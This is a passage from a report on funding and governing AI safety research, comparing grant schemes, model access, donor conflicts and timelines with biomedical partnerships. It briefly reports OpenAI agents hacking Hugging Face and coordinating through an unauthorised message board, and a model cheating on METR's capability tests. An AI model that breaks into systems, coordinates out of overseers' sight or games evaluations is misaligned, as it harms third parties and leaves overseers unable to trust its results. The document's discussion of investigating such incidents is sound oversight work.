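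The partnership's staff had some power to investigate. EFPIA's *Industries contribution to IMI projects* describes how staff examined the companies' yearly declarations and could audit a company's valuation method if its external auditor found gaps. The successor programme also counts some of the companies' related work outside the funded projects. For that work, the Innovative Health Initiative's *IHI IKAA Certification ToR Templates* require a certificate from an independent auditor and bar EU bodies from auditing the costs. EU bodies may check only the valuation method, and only if the certificate leaves them unsure.

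A partner may also promise more than it delivers. Members of a European supercomputing partnership contributed €18.4 million of the €420 million they had promised in kind, about 4%, according to Science|Business' *Joint undertakings have mixed success in securing private resources* (2024).

AI partnerships face the same valuation problem with model credits, which let researchers use a developer's model up to a set value. A developer can count $1 million of credits at the price a customer would pay or at the cost of the computing, which may be far lower. It spends nothing on credits that researchers never use. The choice of method could change who appears to fund most of a programme. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to provide two-thirds of the AI Biosecurity Lab's total, because their in-kind support is valued at up to £200 million and the public contribution is £100 million. If that support cost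 them only 30% of its stated value, they would be spending £60 million, or three-eighths of the total. IMI's rule of counting costs incurred would give the lower figure.

### A model can change after delivery

A company that makes a compound can't alter it after a laboratory has received it. The company may have attached conditions to the compound's use or to publication, and it can refuse to send more. But the researchers can finish their experiment with the supply they have, and another laboratory can later test the same molecule.

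Researchers who use a frontier model usually send requests to the developer's computers, so the developer keeps control of the model. The developer can cap the number of requests, add a safeguard that blocks some of them, replace the model with a new version, or close the account. Any of these could happen halfway through a study, for reasons unrelated to the research. Because the model can be replaced, a team that measures deception in March and again in September may be comparing two different systems.

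Safety researchers are unusually exposed to being blocked or monitored by the developer whose model they study. A team studying jailbreaks has to try them on the model, so an automatic filter may treat the team as an attacker. The developer may also be able to read the prompts and see what the researchers are looking for before they publish. By contrast, a drug company that sends a compound to a university learns about the experiments only when someone tells it.

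| | Compound | Cloud computing | Access to a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it during the study | The researchers | The cloud company | The developer |
| Can the supplier change it? | No, once delivered | Yes, but usually with little effect on results | Yes, and results may change |
| Can the supplier watch the work? | No | To a limited extent | Often, through the prompts |
| Can researchers replace it? | Sometimes, from another maker | Yes, from another cloud company | No, if they are studying that model |

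Researchers can avoid much of this by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has released its internal parameters. They can keep a copy and run it for as long as they like. This works well for testing a training method, but a team that wants to know how a particular company's closed model behaves needs access to that model.

### What access programmes leave unstated

Many developers and universities offer researchers free or discounted access to AI models or computing. In *After the Award* (2026), Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, examined what such programmes tell applicants. She collected the public terms of 15 academic access programmes on 19 September 2026 and kept the ten that met criteria she had set in advance. Frontier developers ran six of the ten, universities or groups of universities ran three, and a public agency ran one. Some offered credits and others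 offered user accounts or computing time. She coded each set of terms twice with the help of AI models, and each pass was done without access to the other's answers.

She had expected many hidden entry requirements, but both passes found only three across all ten programmes. Nine programmes stated who could apply but were much vaguer about what happened after an award.

| What the public terms left out | Programmes out of ten |
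|---|---|
| How long access lasts | 6 |
| Any measure of use or results | 7 |
| Who is responsible for use and for added team members | 5 or 7 |
| A clear route from the award to the intended use | 8 or 9 |

Where the table gives two numbers, the two passes disagreed. The duration figure is reliable because both passes produced the same answer for every programme. The last row is much less reliable, because the passes agreed on only five of the ten programmes and the count includes cases where an obstacle was only possible. That row also isn't a count of programmes that failed to say which uses they allow, since a programme can describe permitted uses in detail and still leave a researcher unsure whether her university will let her begin.

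Lavinda had that problem herself after winning a workspace for 25 people through one of the programmes. Her university required staff to contact its technology office before acquiring any AI product, even a free one, so she asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public scientific information. The system created a ticket, but 18 days later she had received no substantive reply. This is a single, self-reported case and can't establish how common such delays are, but it shows that a developer can count an award as access given when the intended team has not started.

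The programmes serve science in general, but a safety grantee would face the same gaps. OpenAI's researcher credits last 365 days, the same as a default Alignment Project grant, while Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program states no duration. If a team has one year of credits and its university takes two months to approve their use, the team loses a sixth of its access before the first experiment and has none left for any extra tests a journal's reviewers request. Before designing the study, a grantee therefore needs to know when access ends, which model version it covers and how much notice the developer will give of changes. If the developer won't commit to these, the team can plan a shorter experiment or keep an open-weight model in reserve.

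### Computing in the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project offers in-kind support as well as cash. OpenAI describes access to computing and expert support as optional extras for the funded projects. The backers include Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, which both rent out computing on a large scale. The AI Security Institute lists computing among the things its coalition supports, but its announcement of the 60 projects doesn't give the value or terms of that computing, or mention model credits. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the companies' support is in kind.

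Researchers depend less on the companies that supply computing than on those that supply model access. A team at Stanford that tests a new training procedure can move its code from one cloud company to another, though this takes some time and money. The economists working on incentives may need little computing. A team is most dependent when its experiment requires a particular closed model, and a grant from a government institute doesn't protect it from a change in the developer's terms.

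### An investigation that OpenAI did not pay for

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. OpenAI brought in outside researchers to study the incident, and they published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

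METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took no payment from OpenAI. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher under contract to METR spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. Their review focused on one week in July and did not cover earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could redact the published account, but METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except in the cases it points out.

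The investigation would have complied with a rule that covered only cash payments. Yet the investigators could study only the records and systems that OpenAI let them see, in the time they had on site. Their statement about redactions is valuable because readers can use it to see where OpenAI's control over access might have affected the findings, rather than knowing only that no money changed hands.

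Redwood also needed money to pay its researcher. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, formed Coefficient and have supplied most of its money. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

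Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that organisations like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. He thinks donors can build up expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and regulators can later hire the experts. He has a good case, since Redwood's researcher was available when OpenAI needed outside help. But a funder with financial ties to Anthropic might welcome bad news about OpenAI more than bad news about Anthropic. Nothing suggests such a preference influenced the investigation, and Berger says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

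A spokesperson for the couple said that they had moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The transfer removes a personal financial motive, but the couple did not disclose which non-profit holds the stake, so outsiders can't check whether it pays for research on Anthropic's models or plans to sell the shares.

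### How much money may come from AI shares

Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving. The number comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. She estimated in May that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Spending 10% of that each year would provide $37 billion, which Berger rounds up. The estimate covers every cause, including global health and animal welfare, so AI safety would get only a part. It also assumed both companies would list in 2026. Anthropic did so on 19 November, but OpenAI may not follow until next year, as Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) notes.

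The 10% spending rate looks optimistic for the largest holder of this wealth. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI's commercial arm, is the largest charity in the United States by assets. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times, puts its 2025 grants at $41 million, about 0.02% of those holdings. Giving has since grown quickly. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars. At that pace it would commit about 0.9% of its 2025 holdings in a year, while a 10% rate would require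 almost $17 billion.

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the initial public offering price. Many employees also plan to give, and the company matches their gifts of shares, but many can't sell or donate most of their holdings until spring 2027. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new internal entity, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. In October, Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, found little information on what the fund would support, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had decided who would choose the beneficiaries of their plans.

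These sums change with the share price. CNA's *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026) gives the price at which trading opened, and Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, gives the prices five days later. Applied to the founders' pledge, they produce these values:

| | Share price | Value of the pledge |
|---|---|---|
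| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $150 billion |
| Offering price | $83.00 | $112 billion |
| Close, 24 November | $81.91 | $111 billion |
| Lowest price, 24 November | $75.61 | $102 billion |

Between the first trade and the low point, the pledge lost $48 billion on paper, more than a thousand times the value of the Alignment Project. The fall hardly affects donors' ability to fund safety research, because a far smaller fortune could pay for the whole field. It is more likely to affect when they give. Employees who have watched their shares fall may wait, and an organisation that hired staff expecting their gifts could run short of money.

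When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the staff of its charitable Future Fund resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised, including grants for AI safety. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told Pollard that people in effective altruism, a movement of donors and charities close to both FTX and Anthropic, have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder.

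Coefficient has begun to raise money from more donors. Berger (2026) says in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $1 billion in 2025. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a research centre on philanthropy, that more than $200 million of that year's giving, roughly a fifth, came from other donors. But if many of the new donors work at Anthropic, Coefficient will have more funders without having more independent sources of wealth, because those donors' wealth will rise and fall together.

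Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, goes further, arguing that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Safety research budgets may be less sensitive to share prices than she suggests, because little of this wealth goes to safety research. Her argument is stronger when applied to the founders' motives. A report that lowered Anthropic's share price by 1% would reduce the value of the founders' pledge by about $1.1 billion. Because they have promised that money to charity, the founders could sincerely believe that a damaging report would harm good causes as well as the company.

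### Two drug company fortunes

Biomedical research already has two of the largest charities that owe their wealth to one company. When the drug manufacturer Henry Wellcome died in 1936, his will left all the shares in his company to what became the Wellcome Trust. For fifty years the trust's grants depended on that company's profits. The trust sold about a quarter of the shares to the public in 1986, reduced its holding to about 40% in 1992, and accepted a takeover offer for the rest from the rival drug company Glaxo in 1995. It put the proceeds into a wide range of investments and became one of the world's largest funders of medical research.

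In 1993, early results from Concorde, a trial run by British and French public agencies, showed no lasting benefit from starting people with HIV on AZT, Wellcome's best-known drug, before they had symptoms. The finding was useful for patients, but it threatened a large part of the trust's wealth because the trust still held about 40% of the company. Selling shares reduced this risk, and after 1995 a similar result about one company's drug would have mattered far less to the trust.

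The Wellcome sales suggest that a foundation can diversify gradually without giving up its mission. But the trust largely decided the company's fate when it agreed to sell to Glaxo, and it then lost any say in which drugs the merged company developed or how it tested them.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark has made the opposite choice. Through a holding company, it has about 28% of the shares and about 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Under its charter, the foundation's purposes are to provide a stable basis for its companies and to support science and humanitarian work. It used its power in October 2025, when the company's chair and six other directors agreed to leave after a disagreement with the foundation about the board. The foundation's chair became the company's chair as well. By then Novo Nordisk's shares had lost more than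 half of their value since their peak in 2024, which wiped out much of the foundation's wealth.

The OpenAI Foundation resembles the Novo Nordisk Foundation much more than today's Wellcome Trust. It controls OpenAI and holds about 26% of its equity, plus rights to more shares, and nearly all the foundation's wealth is in the company. It has a reason to keep control that the Wellcome Trust did not have, because its mission is to ensure that AI benefits humanity. With that control, it could insist that OpenAI adopt a safety method its grantees had developed. If it sold its stake, it would be a more independent funder of research on OpenAI's models but might lose the power to make OpenAI use the results. While it keeps control, it is badly placed to be the main funder of tests that could embarrass the company.

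Anthropic's founders could diversify more easily, since they have pledged to give their shares away and the shares now trade publicly. But Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom Pollard interviewed, finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". A donor who pledges shares but keeps them for ten years has the same financial interest in the company throughout.

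Both drug foundations set a better example on disclosure than the non-profit that received the Anthropic stake from Tuna and Moskovitz. Anyone reading a paper funded by the Novo Nordisk Foundation can find out which company the foundation controls and take that into account if the paper is about insulin. Readers of a study of Anthropic's models can't take the non-profit's stake into account in the same way, because they don't know its name.

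The similarity between the Wellcome Trust and AI donors ends with what their grants fund and who else checks the companies. Most Wellcome Trust grants went to basic biology, tropical disease and other work with little bearing on the company's own drugs. Drug regulators examined those drugs with their own staff and legal powers, whatever the trust chose to fund. Some of the new AI wealth pays for groups such as Redwood, whose staff examine the frontier developers directly, and government institutes do only part of this work. Berger told Smith that these institutes have had trouble keeping staff. If donors with AI shares lost interest in research that is awkward for the developers, public bodies would be much less prepared to take it over than drug regulators were in Wellcome's time.

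## Research cycles and the pace of AI development

Research funding is useful only if it reaches researchers while their question still matters. This is seldom a problem for biomedical partnerships, because most diseases change slowly compared with a research programme. AI developers, however, may release several new models between when a researcher applies for a grant and when she publishes.

### Why slow research suits medicine

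The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative took about 13 years to turn an abandoned compound, fexinidazole, into the first treatment for sleeping sickness taken entirely as pills. Its scientists picked the compound in 2005, and European regulators endorsed the drug in November 2018.

Investigators spent some of that time following patients in the main trial for 18 months, because sleeping sickness can return more than a year after a treatment seems to have worked. By the end, treatment had succeeded in 91% of those who took fexinidazole pills and 98% of those who received the older treatment, which requires infusions in hospital. A shorter trial might have missed some relapses and made fexinidazole look more effective than it was.

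The delay harmed patients who needed an easier treatment, but it didn't make the answer obsolete, because the drug still worked against the parasite in 2018. Malaria parasites and bacteria evolve resistance to drugs, but this usually takes years, so biomedical funders can plan well ahead. The Health Effects Institute, for example, uses five-year research plans.

### How long AI safety funds take

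The Alignment Project opened at the end of July 2025 and announced its first awards about seven months later, in February 2026. Applicants had about six weeks to submit a short first proposal, based on the 10 September deadline given by fundsforNGOs, a listings site. The AI Security Institute then took about five months to choose the 60 projects. At the launch, Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, said that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development", according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

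The AI Safety Fund's second round took longer. Opportunity Desk (2024), another listings site, gives deadlines of 20 January 2025 for biosecurity and cybersecurity and 31 January for AI agents and synthetic content. The Frontier Model Forum announced the grantees on 11 December 2025 and linked them to calls the fund had issued on those topics in late 2024. Applicants therefore waited up to 325 days for the public result.

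| Programme | Deadline | Awards announced | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, second round | 20 and 31 January 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 325 and 314 days |
| Alignment Project | 10 September 2025 | February 2026 | About 5 months |
| Multi-agent call | 8 August 2026 | Planned for autumn 2026 | Under 4 months, if on time |

Some of the AI Safety Fund's grantees may have started earlier, because the Frontier Model Forum wrote in December that they had already received their money. The Forum took over from the fund's first manager after June 2025, which probably caused some of the delay, but applicants had already been waiting more than four months by then.

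These timelines are typical for a research funder. A scientist who applies for a standard NIH grant in early February can start in September at the earliest, and often waits until December. AI safety funders have so far followed roughly the same schedule as a public medical agency, even though their field changes much faster.

### How far AI moves before a study appears

METR, the non-profit that investigated OpenAI's agents, tracks AI progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete. Its staff estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, then fit a curve to each model's results to find the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, which they call its 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures difficulty and doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours.

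METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March changed the since-2023 figure to about 129 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

A researcher has to settle the plan of a study by the application deadline, so that is a sensible date to count from. For the AI Safety Fund, assume that a team began work when the fund announced its grants, spent a year on the project and took another 90 days to publish. The year comes from the biosecurity call, as listed in Tel Aviv University's *RFP*, and the 90 days is a guess. The total is 325 + 365 + 90 = 780 days. With a doubling time of 129 days, the time horizon would grow over that period by a factor of

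2^(780 ÷ 129) ≈ 66

If the best model could complete one-hour tasks when the team applied, the best model at publication would be able to complete 66-hour tasks. The table repeats the calculation for other schedules and for METR's slower and faster doubling times. The Alignment Project row assumes 160 days from deadline to award.

| Schedule | Days | Doubling in 196 days | In 129 days | In 89 days |
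|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, one-year project | 780 | 16× | 66× | 435× |
| Alignment Project, one-year project | 615 | 9× | 27× | 120× |
| Award in six weeks, one-year project | 497 | 6× | 14× | 48× |
| Award in six weeks, three-month project, results out in two weeks | 146 | 1.7× | 2.2× | 3.1× |

Faster awards alone would not keep results current. If the AI Safety Fund had paid its grantees on the day of the deadline, the horizon would still have grown more than elevenfold before they published. The project itself takes up most of the remaining time, so a funder that wants current results also has to fund shorter projects.

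Later measurements partly check these figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, soon after the AI Safety Fund's deadlines, had a horizon of about 60 minutes. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached about 17 hours (margin of error 8.5 to 55 hours) in April 2026, a 17-fold rise in just over 13 months. A doubling time of 129 days would have produced a ninefold rise, and one of 89 days a 24-fold rise.

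METR can't measure progress beyond this point as well, because it considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In June it couldn't give a firm figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

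The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But equal proportional increases in the horizon don't represent equal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

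### Which results go out of date

A 66-fold rise in the time horizon doesn't make every study obsolete. Tests of a particular model lose their value fastest, and the AI Safety Fund's first round consisted of research on deployed models. In the second round, the fund gave the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign a grant to evaluate the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can use a computer. If the team finds that agents can't carry out a certain attack, the next model may still be able to. If it finds that they can, later models probably can too, unless developers add safeguards. Reassuring findings about capabilities therefore go out of date sooner than alarming ones, and policymakers should be especially wary of relying on reassuring findings that are two years old.

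Studies of how people use AI are especially likely to go out of date, because researchers can't recruit participants as quickly as developers can release models. Morgan State University's comparison of cybersecurity workers with and without AI tools may describe tools that few people still use by the time it is published. If the researchers publish their tasks and methods, another team can repeat the study with newer tools.

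Theory should last longer than findings about particular models. A theorem by Bergemann and Morris about incentives won't become false when a developer releases a new model, although it may matter less if developers start building AI systems differently. A doctoral student who learns to design good safety tests will also still be useful after the models in her thesis are no longer in use.

AI progress could still make some theory wasteful to fund now. Resolution argues that frontier systems can already make real theoretical progress, and it plans to automate part of its work. If AI agents will soon solve in a week what would take a person three years, a funder might do better to wait, or to pay for computing instead of salaries. Baig and colleagues found that models are still poor at predicting which proposals experts will value, so this argument is weaker for choosing which problems to work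 on.

For tests of current models, the best remedy is to pay for a team in advance. METR typically needs at least one or two weeks to run its tasks on a new model and check the results for cheating, so a team with steady funding and access could report within weeks of a release. A team that had to apply to the AI Safety Fund for each test might wait ten months to start.

### How urgency changes the best length of a grant

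Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two to three years, the Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* in October 2026. AGI is a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In late November, his co-founder Shane Legg estimated a 65% chance of a less demanding version, "Minimal AGI", before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

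Outside forecasters also now expect faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They revised their forecast after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that in January she guessed the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February Anthropic released a model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

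In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast AI changes the world. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones.

Recent evidence suggests a large gap between AI models' performance on benchmark tasks and on real work. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons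 were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap may not last. METR now rates the best models' evaluation designs as borderline acceptable, up from clearly below its standard a year ago.

The Alignment Project's calendar is too slow for a funder who accepts Legg's estimate. If a partnership launched a similar call in December 2026, it would make awards in July 2027 and receive final reports from one-year projects in July 2028. On Legg's estimate, minimal AGI would probably already exist by then. Grants of three to six months with quick renewals would suit such a funder better, and a new doctoral programme would be hard to justify.

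A funder that agrees with Kapoor and colleagues can give researchers three to five years for theory, training and replication. It could also pay for work to help institutions withstand AI-related harm, which they consider the most neglected defence.

The disagreement affects how valuable a long project's results must be for it to compete with a short one. Suppose a long project yields nothing until it ends, and its results would be worthless if AGI arrived first. If a funder puts the chance of AGI arriving first at 65%, the results would have to be almost three times as valuable as those of a short project that finishes in time (1 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 2.9). At a 10% chance, they would have to be only about 1.1 times as valuable. These assumptions are harsh on long projects, because researchers usually learn something along the way and people will still need to understand AI systems after AGI arrives.

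The dispute has little bearing on tests of particular models. Both sides expect capabilities to improve quickly, so both should want those tests to be short and frequent.

### When biomedical funders moved fast

The problems Covid-19 posed changed from week to week, so some biomedical funders abandoned their usual schedules. RECOVERY, a British trial led by Oxford University researchers, compared treatments for patients hospitalised with the disease. The researchers drafted a protocol on 10 March 2020 and enrolled their first patient nine days later. Public agencies paid for most of the trial, with support from the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation, and drug companies donated some of the treatments tested later.

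On 16 June, 98 days after the first draft, the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those given it died within 28 days, compared with 41.4% of those given usual care. It did not help patients who didn't need oxygen. The National Health Service (NHS) began recommending the drug the same day. Earlier that month, the researchers had reported that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were already prescribing, did not save lives.

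Fast Grants made awards even faster. The economist Tyler Cowen, the scientist Patrick Hsu and the Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison launched it in April 2020 with private donations. Scientists could complete the application in half an hour, and the founders promised decisions within 48 hours, though later rounds took up to two weeks. Fast Grants gave out more than $50 million in over 260 grants. One supported a saliva test developed at Yale, which US regulators authorised that August. In *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), the founders reported that 64% of the recipients they surveyed said their work would not have happened without the money.

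Fast Grants is weak evidence about coalitions, because no government or company had to approve its decisions. ACTIV, which the NIH announced on 17 April 2020, is much closer to a co-funding partnership. The Foundation for the NIH coordinated the partners, which included US agencies and rival drug companies. They reviewed hundreds of possible treatments and wrote master protocols, which let investigators add or drop a drug without designing a new trial.

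The first of these trials began on 4 August, 109 days after the announcement. On 26 October the investigators stopped giving hospital patients an antibody from Eli Lilly because it was unlikely to help. The partnership of government and competing companies had produced a useful negative result a little over six months after it was announced. It still took much longer than RECOVERY to start its first trial, partly because the partners were choosing among new drugs and the United States had no single health service through which to run a trial.

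Some of the pandemic's quick research was poor. Bugin and Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found in *Trends in COVID-19 therapeutic clinical trials* (2021) that only about 5% of the trial arms they reviewed were both randomised and large enough to give a clear answer. Even a large randomised trial could be disputed. Fast Grants helped pay for one such trial in Brazil, in which the antidepressant fluvoxamine reduced a combined measure of hospital transfers and long stays in emergency care. In 2022 the FDA declined to authorise the drug for Covid-19, partly because it doubted that the measure captured what mattered to patients. A later ACTIV trial found that fluvoxamine did not speed recovery.

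### What AI safety has and lacks

RECOVERY's researchers could use a health service that already had research staff in hospitals across the country. Regulators approved the trial in days, and doctors already had supplies of dexamethasone. The researchers needed only 28 days to see whether each patient survived, and they enrolled more than 11,000 patients in three months because so many people were ill.

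AI safety researchers can run experiments even faster. They can copy an open-weight model thousands of times and, like Chen and colleagues' agents, try a training method in half an hour. Most delays have other causes. Researchers have no network of laboratories with standing access to closed models, so each team has to arrange its own access. They also have no agreed outcome comparable to death within 28 days, except for narrow failures.

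Adoption is a further obstacle. NHS doctors could prescribe dexamethasone on the day of the announcement without its maker's agreement, but a new training method would need AI developers' cooperation.

A partnership could copy the master protocol more easily. Its members could agree on one set of tests, keep it hidden from developers, and use it on each new model as it came out, much as ACTIV's investigators added drugs to their trials. They would negotiate the rules for access and publication once, before anyone knew which developer's model would do badly.

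### One funder or several

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Pirate Wires reported in *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) that the organisations announced the grant in July 2026 and that Berger called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". By Transformer's count, Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in all of 2024.

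Taking six weeks instead of the Alignment Project's seven months saved about 170 days, and METR's time horizon would more than double in that time. A single funder can move faster because it doesn't have to agree terms with partners, run an open competition or reconcile several sets of scores. Resolution also doesn't have to reapply every year, and its staff can plan around a large computing budget.

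Coefficient gave up several checks in exchange. The Alignment Project's applicants had to compete with hundreds of others and satisfy a separate final panel. Resolution's announcement mentions no competing proposals or outside panel. Pirate Wires dates the organisation's founding to June, so the talks must have begun before it had any record. Coefficient therefore had to judge the founders and their plan. Resolution will also use a small part of the money to fund other researchers, so that one judgment affects them too.

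Losing the review may matter less than it seems, since the safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study often disagreed about which proposals were better. But a coalition that spreads its money over 60 projects can tolerate misjudging many of them, whereas if Coefficient has misjudged Resolution, that one mistake could waste most of the grant. Coefficient has held back part of the money, but this gives limited protection because its release doesn't depend on the quality of the research.

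Coefficient could have restored some of this review without delaying the start. A new organisation needs months to hire, so outside experts could examine its research plan while it spends the first few million dollars, and Coefficient could use their findings to decide how much of the rest to give it.

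## Governance rules that carry over, and what they need to work

A fund whose donors make the products under study needs more than the outside review Coefficient could have added. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has worked under a fuller set of rules since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) shares the institute's costs with the carmakers whose emissions it regulates. The two sides often disagree about how strict emission limits should be, but each needs health research that the other will accept.

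### How the Health Effects Institute works

The Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) sets out the institute's governance rules. Government and industry contribute balanced amounts, so neither side can claim that the other bought the results. Sponsors such as the EPA and carmakers approve the board's members, so they can keep out people they distrust, but nobody affiliated with a sponsor can serve on the board. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor.

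Sponsors, academics and environmental groups can all suggest research topics, but a research committee with no ties to sponsors makes the final choice. The committee writes the calls for proposals, asks outside experts to score the applications and recommends studies to the board. It then follows each study's progress. Independent auditors check a study midway and at the end if it involves human subjects or if regulators are likely to rely on it.

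A separate review committee judges the finished work, which is sensible because the people who chose a study have some reason to defend it. The reviewers can require changes and write a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses. The institute makes all results and underlying data public, except confidential material such as participants' personal details, so a sponsor can't suppress a finding it dislikes.

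The institute takes no policy positions, so a carmaker can accept a study showing that exhaust damages lungs and still argue that a proposed limit would cost too much. Sponsors renew their support every five years, around a new research plan. By then the institute has usually published many studies, so a sponsor has to judge the whole programme, not just the latest unwelcome result.

The General Accounting Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, reviewed the institute after six years. Its *Air Quality Standards* (1986) reported that EPA and industry officials both considered the research credible and objective, and that the EPA got $2 of research for every federal dollar. The officials were praising work they had paid for, but they had opposing interests, so if the institute had favoured one side, the other would probably have complained.

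Independence also had drawbacks. The EPA rated at least 44% of the research highly relevant to its current regulatory questions, so a large share may have been less useful, and GAO recommended more open dialogue between the two organisations. The institute had also finished only four of its 49 projects. An AI safety fund would need to adopt the same rules but finish projects faster.

### The Six Cities reanalysis

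The institute's best-known work was a check on research by others. In 1993 a Harvard team led by Douglas Dockery reported on 8,111 adults followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, the team found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, than in the least polluted, Portage, Wisconsin. Two years later, a larger study using American Cancer Society records found that the death rate was 17% higher in the areas with the most fine-particle pollution than in those with the least.

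The EPA relied on both studies when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress questioned the findings and demanded the raw data. The Harvard researchers had promised their participants confidentiality, so they refused to publish the records but agreed to open them to a team chosen by the Health Effects Institute.

The institute picked a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and a panel of outside experts oversaw the work. Krewski's team first checked samples of the data against the original questionnaires and death certificates and found few errors. A programming mistake had cut short the records of some people in the Harvard study who had moved house, losing about 1% of the total follow-up time. When the team recalculated the main results, they got 28% for the Harvard study, where the original figure was 26%, and 18% for the Cancer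 Society study, where it was 17%.

They then tested whether something other than pollution could explain the deaths, trying different statistical models and adding variables that the first researchers had not used, including the cities' climates, incomes and health services. The main finding, a link between fine particles and deaths, held up. The link was stronger among people with less schooling. Sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, was also associated with deaths, and including it weakened the link with fine particles. This left some doubt about how much of the harm came from fine particles alone.

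The Health Effects Institute now presents the project as a model for evaluating science that affects policy. The political dispute continued, and in 2013 a committee of the House of Representatives subpoenaed the EPA for the data again. But opponents could no longer say that nobody outside the original teams had checked the work, and the institute had managed the check without exposing participants' records.

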